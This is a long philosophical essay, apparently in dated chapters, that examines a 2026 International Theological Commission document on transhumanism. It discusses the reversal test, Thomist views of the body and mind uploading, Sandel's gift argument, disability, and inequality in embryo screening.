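The main philosophical reply to people who distrust enhancement is Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the distrust is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers in which most people preferred the service they already had. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

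The test applies to anything that comes in degrees, such as intelligence or length of life:

1. Take a proposed change that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad as well.
3. If they think so, ask them to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If they cannot explain it, suspect status quo bias.

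*V(x)* is how good the consequences are at level *x*, and *x*₀ is the present level. Someone who rejects a small change *d* in both directions believes that *V(x₀ + d)* and *V(x₀ − d)* are both lower than *V(x₀)*, so they believe the present level is at or near a peak of the curve. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one, and anyone who believes it is should give a reason.

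Bostrom and Ord apply this to lifespan. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, worried in its report *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might be worth less to those who lived them, but added that it would not favour shortening lives either. It therefore needed to explain why the present span was about right. That is harder to do because American life expectancy rose by thirty years over the twentieth century. Someone who had used the same reasoning in 1900 would have opposed an increase that almost everyone now welcomes.

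Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations. Evolution may already have produced the best level, but natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness, and it took place in very different conditions. The change may be expensive, though many of the costs arise only once, while the benefits last. It may be risky, but the surprises could also be good. Lastly, some philosophers think that people have a duty to benefit only those who will exist anyway, not to create better-off people. This is no objection to giving longer lives to people already alive.

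They offer a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy lives by ten years, and a safe drug slows ageing just enough to make up for it. Most people would want the drug. Years later the pollution clears, and those who took the drug can expect ten extra years. Hardly anyone would tell them to take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespan back to what it was. If it is good to let them keep the extra years, there is a strong case that the drug would have been good even without the pollution.

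### What the Commission could answer

Bostrom and Ord make two concessions that help the Commission. They consider only whether the consequences would be good on balance, and allow that some acts may be wrong for other reasons. They also admit that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

The Commission could therefore concede the point about lifespan and keep most of its argument. It has never claimed that eighty years is the ideal length for a life, and it praises medicine for improving public health (§47). Its claim about purposes does not concern the right level of anything either. The reversal test cannot distinguish someone who knows what they want ten more years for from someone who has no idea.

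On norms, the Commission could borrow from the American philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden". Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass their test, because he seems to believe that parents already control their children too much and so would welcome less control. The Commission similarly thinks the "cult of the body" has already gone too far (§47). This position is consistent, but the Commission would have to specify which existing forms of control people should give up and explain why vaccines and heart surgery are not among them.

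The Commission could also accept every step of the double reversal. The people in that story take the drug to prevent a loss, which makes it therapy, and afterwards they only decline to harm themselves. They never set out to enhance anyone. Because the Commission cares about intentions as well as results, it can approve of both decisions and still object to a person who seeks the same extra years directly. But it can then no longer argue that the extra years themselves make people less human, since the people in the story have them too.

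The test may not apply to the Commission's remaining objection, which is to replacing the human being altogether (§§16, 23), because "human" does not look like a level on a scale. Bostrom and Ord anticipate this in a footnote, where they imagine a long series of poisonings, each followed by a cure and a recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than anyone is today. They ask at which point anyone should have refused the cure or kept the poison. The Commission could reply that many small steps can cross a real boundary even when no single step does, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. That is true, but it does not tell anyone where to stop. To use this reply against longer lives, the Commission would need to identify something that a person of 80 still has and a person of 150 has lost, and it could not be mortality, since both will die.

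## March 2026: the argument from the body and from birth

The International Theological Commission bases its objection to replacing the human being on the view that a person is a living body, which nobody designed or earned for themselves. It accuses transhumanists and posthumanists of treating this body as a faulty product. It also thinks they forget that everyone began as a child and depends on other people.

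### The body as faulty material

The first of the Commission's four charges is that both movements judge the human condition negatively (§57). The Commission argues that they dream of reinventing humanity because they are dissatisfied with its "limitations and defects", and asks whether resentment of real life is a good starting point for progress. It does not object to people who fight unjust conditions, only to those who reject "the nature of things" and themselves, above all by seeing the body as an obstacle. It adds that this view reduces the person to a bundle of sensations or "optimised projects", and the body to imperfect raw material (§60).

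An earlier passage on cosmetic surgery and drugs describes how this happens in ordinary life (§47). People who keep remodelling their bodies begin to see them as objects, and end up thinking of themselves as owning a body instead of being one. They admire an ideal body but find it hard to love their real one, which tires and ages.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the charge some support. Bostrom writes that "nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned", and his examples include cancer, malaria, dementia, ageing and "cognitive shortcomings". He also traces murder, torture and racism to human nature, and says that Mother Nature, had she been a real parent, would have gone to jail for child abuse and murder. Yet the Vatican would not object to most of this list, since it also wants doctors to cure cancer. The two sides disagree about ageing and the ordinary limits of human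 thought. Someone can want to overcome those limits without despising the body, and a person who hopes to keep their body for three hundred years may well value it.

Christians, like transhumanists, hope for a changed body. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Placuit Deo* (2018), a letter to bishops about salvation, ends with St Paul's promise that Christ "will change our lowly body". The Commission says that sin has caused disorder between body and spirit in every human being (§141). Discontent with the present human condition therefore can't be all that is wrong with transhumanism.

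The Congregation and Bostrom disagree more deeply about the source of evil. The Congregation teaches that evil does not originate in matter and that the most damaging evil comes from a person's own heart (§7 of the letter). Bostrom treats cruelty as one more flaw in a human nature that people may reform. If the Congregation is right, even perfecting the body would not address the most damaging evil.

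### The soul as the form of the body

The Commission replaces the picture of an owner and a possession with a much older one, in which the immortal soul "gives form", meaning that it unifies matter and organises it into a living body (§62). The idea comes from Aristotle, and Thomas Aquinas adapted it in the thirteenth century. For Aristotle, a thing's form is what makes its matter the kind of thing it is. He wrote that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul. A soul in this sense makes flesh a living human being, rather than sitting inside a body as a driver sits in a car. A corpse has no soul, so it is a human body only in name.

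It follows that the body is "essential to the identity of the person" (§134). When someone breaks a leg, the person is injured, rather than something he owns. The Commission concedes in a note that Christians have also used an older scheme of body, soul and spirit, and it calls the two accounts complementary. Both hold that the body is part of the person, which is all that the Commission's case against transhumanism and posthumanism requires.

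The word "immortal" causes a difficulty. Catholics believe that the soul survives death and waits for the resurrection of the body, so something of the person can exist without a body. This seems to concede much of what believers in uploading want. Aquinas noticed the problem and answered that "my soul is not I", meaning that a soul without its body is incomplete. His followers still disagree about whether the person exists at all between death and resurrection. The Commission likewise holds that the resurrection saves people completely (§153). But because it accepts that something of the person survives the loss of the body, it has to argue that a computer could not take the body's place.

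### What follows for mind uploading

The Commission mentions uploading only in passing. It observes that people may come to regard self-awareness as information to transfer to media "more resistant than human flesh" (§46), and it complains that transhumanist dreams rest on a knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties" (§41). It does not develop an argument against uploading, but its account of the soul implies one:

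1. A person is a living human body, which the soul organises.
2. A scan records how a brain is arranged. It does not capture the soul, since a new person comes into being through "a direct action of God" (§135).
3. A computer that runs the record is matter organised as a computer, not as a living human body.
4. The running program is therefore not the person who went into the scanner, however good the likeness. If the scan destroyed the brain, that person has died.

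Faster scanners and better brain maps make no difference to this argument, which would apply to a flawless emulation too.

A defender of uploading would deny the first step. In *Mind Children*, the book that Hayles reacted against, Hans Moravec contrasted two theories of what a person is. According to "body-identity", a person is the stuff of a particular body, while according to "pattern-identity", which he preferred, a person is the pattern and process going on in that body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He could support this by pointing out that a body replaces most of its atoms over the years while the person remains.

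A follower of Aquinas can agree with Moravec that a person survives the replacement of their atoms, because a form also stays the same while its matter changes. Both views identify a person by how matter is organised, but they differ over whether that organisation can leave one body and enter another. Moravec thinks it can, much as a file can move between machines. For the Commission, the form is the life of one particular organism, so a scan would record it without transferring it.

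The pattern theory also has to face the puzzle of copies that Bostrom leaves open. If two computers run the same scan, one in Rome and one in Oxford, they cannot both be the patient, since an operator could delete one and leave the other running. Defenders have several ways out:

- They can hold that the patient survives only if there is exactly one copy. But then whether the patient is alive in Rome depends on what a technician does in Oxford.
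- They can follow the English philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. People should care whether someone will carry on their memories, intentions and character, and two such successors need not be worse than one. This gives up the claim that the upload *is* the patient and denies that the patient has lost anything important.
- They can replace the neurons one at a time, the slower method that Bostrom describes. There is then no rival copy and no obvious moment of death.

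Gradual replacement of neurons with artificial ones is the hardest case for the Commission. It would presumably accept one artificial neuron, as it accepts a pacemaker, but hold that the human being has died by the time the whole brain is artificial and housed in a machine. Neither §62 nor §134 helps determine when that death occurs.

Asking the upload would not settle the matter, because it would remember the patient's childhood and say the procedure had worked whichever theory was true. The patient would have to choose a theory of identity before the operation, and would die if the choice was wrong.

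### The comparison with Gnosticism

The Commission finds in the two movements "many features" of what Francis called neo-Gnosticism (§61). The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith sums up the ancient version in a note to its letter. Gnosticism arose in the first and second centuries and took many forms, but in general its followers believed that a spark of the divine Spirit lived inside them, cut off from God by a fall at the beginning of things. They considered the body foreign to their real humanity. Through secret knowledge, or *gnosis*, they believed they could learn what they were and free the spark to return to God. In many Gnostic texts, an inferior and ignorant maker creates the material world. Some historians, including Michael Williams and Karen King, doubt that these groups had enough in common to deserve a single name.

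Francis at first used the label for people inside the Church. Catholic News Agency's *The faith confronting Neo-Pelagianism and Neo-Gnosticism* quotes his description of "elite groups offering a higher spirituality, generally disembodied". In the 2018 letter, the Congregation described Neo-Gnostics more broadly, as people who look for a "merely interior" salvation. They try to free the person from the body and from a material universe in which they see no trace of a Creator, only meaningless matter that is "easily manipulated by the interests of man". The letter does not mention transhumanism. The Congregation cautions that it is recalling only "general common features", since modern secular society differs greatly from the world of the early Christians.

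Applying the label to transhumanists and posthumanists was thus the Commission's own step. The label fits uploading best. Moravec's "mere jelly" could almost be a Gnostic's description of the flesh, and in his story, as in Gnosticism, special knowledge frees the real self from the body. The label fits life extension badly, because a Gnostic would have been appalled by the prospect of living in a body for a thousand years.

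The underlying beliefs differ as well. Gnostics thought the spark came from outside the material world and hoped it would return there, whereas most transhumanists are materialists who, like More, hold that a mind always needs some physical form. The comparison is weakest for critical posthumanists such as Hayles, Braidotti and Wolfe, who insist on embodiment. Many transhumanists do share with the neo-Gnostics described by the Congregation the belief that matter has no purposes of its own and is there for people to rework, but many people who have never wished to leave their bodies believe this too.

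In the same letter, the Congregation criticises neo-Pelagianism alongside neo-Gnosticism, and neo-Pelagianism is the better label for transhumanism. It is named after Pelagius, a fifth-century teacher who held that God's grace only helps human freedom from outside, as a good example does. Neo-Pelagians expect salvation from their own strength or from "purely human structures" (§3 of the letter). This view is very close to the self-deification that the Commission attacks in §161, and people can hold it without despising matter. Yet in §61 the Commission takes over only the letter's criticism of neo-Gnosticism. Most transhumanists are materialists, which is an objection to calling them neo-Gnostics but would not be an objection to calling them neo-Pelagians.

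### Everyone was first a child

The Commission's positive case begins with birth (§§86–89). Parents give life rather than manufacture it, and nobody makes himself or herself. Each person starts in "original passivity", existing and welcomed by others before being able to do anything. Independence grows out of this, because children who can rely on love learn to act freely. The Commission therefore calls dependence on love "the condition of autonomy" (§88). It complains that transhumanists, and posthumanists even more, forget that a human being is "first and foremost a child" (§86).

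The Commission therefore sees a child as someone whom parents receive with gratitude and accompany in growth, not as "a void to be filled" through constant development. It also concludes that people who want to enhance humanity should spend less effort on planning a being beyond childhood and more on giving every family the social and economic conditions to welcome and raise children (§89).

The undeniable fact that everyone is born counts heavily against the ideal of a wholly self-made person, but much less against any particular enhancement. A child who receives one language from her parents may learn three more, and the Commission says that people both receive their identity and develop it (§112). If people may develop a gift, the fact that it is a gift cannot show which developments go too far.

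The account of childhood is also idealised, since some parents did not want their children and some neglect them. The Commission knows this, and elsewhere it traces many forms of poverty to a lack of love (§110). It answers that God willed and loved each person before birth (§100). For readers who do not believe this, the claim that others wanted and welcomed each of us is true of only some people.

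In §117 the Commission extends the argument to the sexed body. It says that people recognise through their bodies that others brought them into being, and it asks them to accept their sex as "a gift and not as a prison". Bostrom, by contrast, defends "morphological freedom", meaning wide individual discretion over which technologies to apply to oneself, and cites sex reassignment as a case where Western culture still has to become more accepting. Here too, the Commission needs a further reason why the sex people are born with must stay as it is. It offers one in §136, where it describes sexual difference as ordered to communion and new life.

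### Disability and dependence

The next paragraph (§118) concerns disability. The Commission writes that dependence and vulnerability are "integral elements of every human experience", and that disabled people make this visible. It denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities, but it thinks that a disability can be an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty". It also presents the voice of disabled people as a challenge to the "culture of waste", which it detects in certain transhumanist and posthumanist arguments.

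The Commission cites *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, for its point about dependence. MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers had usually written as if people were healthy adults, and had treated the disabled as "them" and never as "us". Everyone is helpless in infancy, and most people are again in illness or old age. He argued that even the ability to reason for oneself develops only through years of care from others. A good life therefore needs virtues for giving and receiving help as well as virtues for independence.

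MacIntyre's argument counts against anyone who hopes to need nobody. But enhanced people would still need surgeons, engineers and software updates, and probably friends. Dependence is part of human life, but it doesn't follow that people should keep every form of it. A deaf adult who accepts a cochlear implant, for example, is not denying that they depend on others.

The paragraph also departs from the Commission's earlier position. In 2004 the Commission wrote that gene therapy for Down's syndrome would release a "real identity" that a defective gene had blocked. In 2026 it says disability seems to be "an inescapable element of the identity of the disabled person". The two statements can hardly both be true of the same person. The newer one is closer to how many disabled people describe themselves, but it makes cures harder to explain, since a complete cure would then remove part of who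 someone is. The Commission does not mention the change, though it admits that it is "on very delicate ground" and that the subject "deserves much more in-depth consideration".

Disability scholars have given some of that consideration, and they do not all agree. The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability is a way of being different and does not by itself make a life worse, though prejudice often does. Gregor Wolbring, a scholar at the University of Calgary who was born without legs, objects to enhancement more directly. He warns that if every unmodified body counts as defective, people who cannot afford the modifications will become a new class of disabled people. His objection closely resembles the charge in §57 but does not depend on theology.

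On the other side, the American philosopher Anita Silvers, who had had polio, attacked the assumption that medicine should restore "normal" functioning. On this view, someone who gets around well in a wheelchair has little reason to walk badly instead. Her argument allows for devices that work in unusual ways, and perhaps for some that work better than ordinary limbs. It also undermines the Commission's distinction in §55 between treatment and enhancement, which depends on what is "normal or average". The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes goes further and counts disabled people who use advanced technology among his movement's natural allies.

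### Gifts without a giver: Sandel and his critics

The idea of life as a gift also has a secular defender. In *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly*, Sandel (2004) first sets aside two familiar objections to genetic enhancement. He argues that it does not take away a child's freedom to choose its own traits, because no child has that freedom. He accepts that unequal access is a real problem, but says governments could subsidise the treatment. He then asks what would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and open to all.

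Sandel objects to "the drive to mastery", which makes people forget that their talents are not wholly their own doing. Parents feel this most sharply, because they care deeply about children whose qualities they did not choose. He thinks they owe a child both an accepting love that affirms the child as it is and a transforming love that seeks its good. Ambitious parents let the transforming love crowd out the accepting love. Sandel finds the same fault in high-pressure schooling and sports coaching, so he does not think genes are a special case. He approves of medicine because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish.

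Growth hormone is one of Sandel's examples. American regulators had approved it for healthy children in the shortest one per cent, which meant boys with a projected adult height under five feet three inches and girls under four feet eleven. If children without a hormone deficiency may have it, he asks, why not a child of average height who wants to make the basketball team? Each treatment might benefit the child. But he doubts that anyone wants to live in a society where parents feel they must spend a fortune to make healthy children a few inches taller.

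The philosopher Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that a desire for mastery does not make an act wrong. Kurtulmuş (2018) sets out her argument in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel’s The Case Against Perfection*. People who want mastery as a means to something else, such as a child's health, still value something beyond their own will. People who want it as one goal among several may still welcome good things that come unplanned. Even someone who wants only mastery may act permissibly. Kamm imagines a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to gain power over nature, and argues that nobody should stop him even though he is not admirable.

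In the 2007 book version of his essay, Sandel answered that he was worried about enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" and was not judging individual motives. He added that people who alter themselves to meet the demands of a competitive society give up on changing that society. This answer makes his position more plausible, but it also turns it into a criticism of a culture, which is hard to use in judging any one patient. The Commission's charge of resentment is also hard to apply to individuals.

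Sandel thinks his argument works whether people see themselves as creatures of "nature, God, or fortune". The Commission cannot treat these as interchangeable, because it denies that any human being exists by chance (§100). Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, argues that Sandel's ideal of openness to what nobody has asked for is not even fully compatible with belief in God. If God wills every child, then someone did ask for the child, even if the parents are surprised. Sandel's support therefore helps the Commission less than it might seem. Believers have a reason for gratitude that he lacks, because they have a giver to thank. Without a giver, it is less clear why good fortune should make people reluctant to improve on it.

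Bostrom's 2005 essay is a reply to other critics, chiefly the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had asked for respect for the "special gift" of human nature. Besides pointing out that some of nature's gifts are harmful, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its "causal origin". He suggests that people who read, drive cars and live three times as long as a hunter-gatherer might already look posthuman to one, yet they have not lost their dignity through these changes.

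The Commission makes a similar distinction when it quotes *Dignitas infinita* on a dignity that everyone has from the beginning and that each person's choices may express or obscure (§111). It must also agree with Bostrom that a person's worth does not depend on the method of conception. He recalls that critics in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they came from a test tube, and that the prediction proved false. The Commission disapproves of artificial fertilisation, but on its own principles a child conceived that way has full dignity. So when it says that life is "given, not produced" (§86), it can only be criticising how some adults treat the making of children, not saying that the children are worth less.

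Sandel's last argument concerns what successful people owe to everyone else. As long as talent is partly luck, the talented have a reason to share what their talent earns. If parents could order their children's talents, he fears, the successful would think of themselves as self-made and see those at the bottom as people who should have been repaired. Kurtulmuş replies that luck would not disappear, since two people with identical genes can still meet very different fortunes. That is true, but Sandel fears what the successful would believe, and people who paid for their advantages may easily overlook the remaining luck.

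## March 2026: the argument about inequality and the poor

Sandel feared that people who bought their children's talents would feel less obliged to share what those talents earned. The International Theological Commission makes a broader argument of this kind across the document's first two chapters and conclusion.

The argument starts from what the Commission calls "individualistic and elitist perfectionism" (§58). If people are acceptable only when they "become more perfect", some people now living may come to seem "superfluous". Humanity could then split into a superior group, with tools that might even make it immortal, and a primitive group heading for extinction (§59). The Commission complains that nobody has said whether wealth, culture or willingness to experiment would determine who belongs to which group, or who would have the power to decide. Hospitals and schools grew out of needs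 that people share, so a divided humanity might stop maintaining them, and family life would suffer too (§59). The Commission also calls the dream of a new humanity "a sort of mass distraction" from urgent problems (§63). It wants history judged from its victims' side (§97), and it ends by warning that the weakest people face the greatest risks (§164).

Most of these claims are about how societies behave, so evidence can support or weaken them. The best current test is polygenic embryo screening, because companies already sell it.

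### What parents can buy

A couple produces embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and adds up the effects of many genetic variants to give a score for each disease or trait. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that these services cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Orchid Health, which assesses only health risks, charges $2,500 per embryo. Its competitor Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and sells a health-only package for about $20,000. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) notes that one cycle of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States and that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, does not cover it. The median American household earned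 about $84,000 in 2024.

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of a third company, Nucleus Genomics, nevertheless calls embryo screening "a mass-market product" in Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*. Very few people have used it so far. NPR reports that the companies say they have scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped to create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

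It is also unclear how much benefit these parents get for their money. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the scores are "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy on disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal, and according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), it still offers predictions about intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, however, argues in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a mostly favourable essay, that the method should work in theory because it combines genetic testing of embryos with prediction of traits in adults, both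 well-tested techniques.

### Acceptance on condition of improvement

Embryo screening closely fits §58, because parents rank their embryos and use the ranking to choose which one gets the chance to be born. Catholics who regard an embryo as a human being can take the Commission's phrase about who may "exist or be accepted" literally. The doctrinal office had already condemned this kind of selection in *Dignitas Personae*.

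People who take a different view of embryos may still worry about the children. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, imagines parents telling a child, "We paid for you to be smart", and asking why the school reports are poor. Some philosophers come close to calling improvement a duty. Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should select the child likely to have the best life from among those they could have.

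Actual customers have more mixed motives. Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas with type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he mainly wanted to spare a child the same disease. Max Reilly, a Canadian customer of Herasight, wanted to lower the risk of Alzheimer's, but he and his wife also hoped for the smartest children possible. Neither man suggests he would love an ill or average child less, and the Commission offers no evidence that parents like them do.

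The word "superfluous" is unfair to Bostrom, the transhumanist whom the Commission cites first. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he imagines someone painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion similar people. He says people should strongly resist this, because "human beings are not disposable". He applies the same reasoning to posthumans and concludes that existing people should have the chance to become posthuman rather than be replaced.

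### Could humanity split in two?

The split in §59 would happen only if enhancement made a large difference, stayed out of most people's reach, and passed from parents to children. Current embryo screening does not meet the first condition. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the top-scoring embryo in a batch would be about 2.5 IQ points above the batch's average.

Supporters of Herasight's newer test claim more. By their figures, the IQs of children of the same parents vary with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, of which 9.3 points of uncertainty remain after the test's prediction. The predictable part therefore has a standard deviation of √(10.6² − 9.3²), or about 5.1 points. Of five embryos, the one with the highest predicted IQ would on average be 1.16 of these standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about six points. That would move a child from the middle of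 the population to about the 66th percentile, which is a real advantage but would not make the child a new kind of human being.

If a wealthy group selected embryos in every generation and married only within itself, its gains might in theory add up to 30 points in five generations, which would take more than a century. Other techniques might work faster. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to repair disease-causing genes in embryos. Some futurists hope to combine screening and editing with artificial wombs and laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, a package they call the "Gattaca Stack" after a 1997 film about a society of genetic castes. Katie Hasson, director of the Center for Genetics and Society, sees in it a vision of "a superior form of humanity", which is almost the Commission's own wording. It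 is therefore reasonable to worry that a two-class society could emerge over the next hundred years, though the scenario does not describe 2026 well.

Bostrom would let individuals decide, though he allows restrictions where one person's choice substantially affects others. But if individuals choose and the state stays out, the outcome will depend mostly on what they can afford. The Commission's complaint about the missing rule is therefore fair, unless someone also pays for those who can't.

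The prediction about hospitals and schools is weaker. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest one per cent of American men live 14.6 years longer than the poorest one per cent. That gap is shameful, but it has not stopped rich and poor from paying into the same public pensions. The Commission could reply that rich people still fear cancer and old age, and that solidarity would weaken if they no longer did, though nobody can test that yet.

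### The promise of wide access

Bostrom makes "wide access" one of three basic conditions of the transhumanist project, alongside global security and technological progress. He writes that ideally everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it would be "sub-optimal" if only a tiny elite did. His reasons include fairness, solidarity and self-interest, since wide access improves each person's own chances of getting that opportunity. He admits that technology could widen social inequalities.

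The Declaration by Baily and colleagues asks policy makers to show solidarity with "all people around the globe" and to consider future generations, but it does not commit to making enhancement available to everyone. The movement's left wing does make that commitment. *What is Technoprogressivism?*, a statement from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, insists on good regulation and universal access, and warns that technology could otherwise worsen inequality. The Commission says that transhumanists find it hard to explain what will become of the social and political world (§59), but it does not discuss these writers' attempts to do so.

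Most transhumanists also expect prices to fall. Bostrom (1998) argued in a draft for the movement's FAQ that new technologies are expensive at first, when only research subjects and the very rich can get them, and become cheaper as they become routine. He has since added that societies that find the remaining inequality unacceptable should use progressive taxes and public insurance rather than ban the technology.

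For drugs, the record largely supports him. Combination therapy for HIV cost over $10,000 per patient per year when it was introduced in 1996. It now costs less than $50 a year in poor countries, and more than 30 million people take HIV drugs. Metformin, the diabetes drug in the proposed TAME trial on ageing, is already a cheap generic, so if it did slow ageing, poor countries could afford it from the start. Many devices, such as mobile phones, also started out expensive and became cheap.

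But the price of HIV drugs collapsed after 2001 because Indian manufacturers offered generic versions and campaigners fought over patents. Governments then paid for most of the treatment. Before the drugs became widely available in Africa, millions of people there died of a disease that patients in Europe were surviving.

IVF is a worse precedent. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and nearly half a century later a cycle still costs an American patient tens of thousands of dollars. Fortune (2025) reports that automation could lower the costs substantially. Israel's public health system already pays for IVF for most women who want a first or second child. The technique is the same in both countries, so the difference is political.

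Bostrom also uses access to argue for speed. He writes that about 150,000 people die every day without having had any chance at the technologies he hopes for, so the sooner those technologies come the better. But if a treatment reaches Malawi ten years after it reaches California, shortening that delay by a year would do as much for Malawians as inventing the treatment a year earlier. By his own reasoning, transhumanists should care about distribution as much as research, but they write far more about research.

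### Advantages that depend on others not having them

Falling prices help less when a benefit is positional, meaning that it lies in being ahead of other people. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 university places and every family buys the same six-point gain in IQ. The same 100 applicants get in, though every family has paid. A family that refused would fall behind, so the choice would become close to an obligation. People who could not or would not take part might then count as defective, as Wolbring warned in connection with disability.

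Bostrom thinks that enhancements that only give people an advantage over others, such as extra height, deserve less emphasis, and he counts intelligence, like health, among the things people value for their own sake. He is partly right, since a cleverer population would probably produce better medicine and more interesting conversation. But intelligence also helps people get university places and jobs, and parents may be buying it for that reason. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

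Timing makes this worse. An adult who could not afford a drug in 2026 can take the cheap version in 2046, but embryo selection is no longer possible for someone who is already 20. By then the children of early customers may have had two decades of better schools and useful friends. The transhumanist reply is therefore strong for an anti-ageing pill but weak for embryo selection, because the first buyers keep their lead even if the price later falls to zero.

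### Are the movements uninterested in births?

The Commission writes that transhumanists and posthumanists no longer speak of procreation and take no interest in new births, except to plan genetically perfect offspring (§59). The claim that they lack interest in births overlooks the pronatalists, who want people to have more children and include several prominent technology enthusiasts. Elon Musk, the owner of Neuralink and father of at least fourteen children, has repeatedly warned that falling birth rates threaten civilisation. Malcolm and Simone Collins, American campaigners for large families, have used genetic scores to choose among their own embryos. Not all pronatalists call themselves transhumanists, but they share the movement's hopes for reproductive technology.

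They also support the second half of the sentence. Noor Siddiqui, the founder of Orchid, likes to say that sex is for fun and embryo screening is for babies. Someone who holds that view is very interested in births, in just the way the Commission dislikes. The Commission would have been accurate if it had complained that some transhumanists want many children and want to choose which ones.

The charge applies better to posthumanists. Haraway adopted the slogan "Make Kin Not Babies" and hopes that the human population will eventually fall, for the sake of other species. She would deny that this shows indifference to children, since she wants more adults to help care for those who are born.

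### Distraction and the poor

Whether these projects divert resources from suffering people (§63) depends a good deal on which project is in question.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Embryo screening so far, if 1,000 couples had each paid the top price | $50 million |
| Starting capital of Altos Labs, a company that studies cell rejuvenation (2022) | $3 billion |
| World Health Organization budget for 2026 and 2027 together | $4.2 billion |
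| Global IVF industry, according to Fortune | $28 billion |

Spending on screening is too small to divert much from anything else. Research on ageing is a more serious case, because one company, Altos, began with more money than the World Health Organization (WHO) plans to spend in a year. But its investors would probably not have given that money to public health, and the WHO's budget shrank mainly because the United States, its largest donor, decided to leave.

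The comparison is more troubling for individual buyers. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that preventing malaria can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the money spent on the most expensive embryo screening could save about ten lives. So could the money spent on a $50,000 car. The Commission would presumably object to the car too, but that objection would apply to everyone who buys luxuries, few of whom are transhumanists.

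Transhumanists can also deny that ageing is a distraction. Bostrom calls ageing the biggest killer in rich countries, and calculates that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy. It also affects low- and middle-income countries, where most people with dementia live. The Commission's point is stronger where people die for lack of cheap remedies that already exist. For example, a bed net can protect a child in Malawi this year, while research on ageing may never help her.

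In §97 the Commission offers a moral standard, which budget figures cannot confirm or refute. It rejects any idea of progress that "risks trampling over the corpses of the defeated", and holds that history cannot reach fulfilment without justice for its victims. The 150,000 people who Bostrom says die each day are also victims, because the technology came too late for them, but he can offer nothing to those already dead, apart from the few whose bodies are frozen. The Commission hopes that God will do them justice (§98). People without that hope can still use the Commission's standard when they plan for the living. It would allow selling a treatment to the rich first if their money helped to bring the price down for others, but would require someone to arrange from the beginning how the poorest will get it.

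The claim in §164 that the poorest face the greatest risk does not hold for every product. It is wealthy couples who undergo IVF for the sake of doubtful scores. If choosing for one trait also brings an unnoticed disease, as Klugman worries it might, their children will be the first to show it. If the scores are worthless, people who could not afford them will have lost nothing. The poor are most at risk when a treatment works and they cannot afford it, as happened with HIV drugs between 1996 and the early 2000s.

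## March 2026: the argument that technology is put in God's place

The International Theological Commission hopes that God will do justice to the victims of history. It also hopes for divinization, a larger gift from God. Its main theological charge against transhumanists is that they try to make a substitute for this gift themselves.

The Commission does not blame transhumanists and posthumanists for wanting more than ordinary human life. It distinguishes a good way of "surpassing" the human, in which people are open to something beyond their own nature, from a bad one, in which they replace or suppress the human being (§23). It quotes Pope Francis's statement that "we become fully human when we become more than human" (§24), and it glimpses the same desire in the dreams of transhumanists and posthumanists (§147). It disagrees with them about how that desire can be fulfilled. The Christian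 way is deification by God, which the Commission calls "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification" (§161).

For the Commission, grace is God himself, so the means and the end are hard to separate. Its dispute with transhumanism is therefore about more than whether to use prayer or engineering. The Commission writes that people need "a saving relationship" and not "an evolutionary leap" (§128), and nobody can produce a relationship alone. A laboratory might build a machine that behaves exactly like a friend, but nobody would have chosen to be a friend. If divinization is friendship with God, better technology would bring transhumanists no closer to it.

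### The sources, from Genesis to Dante

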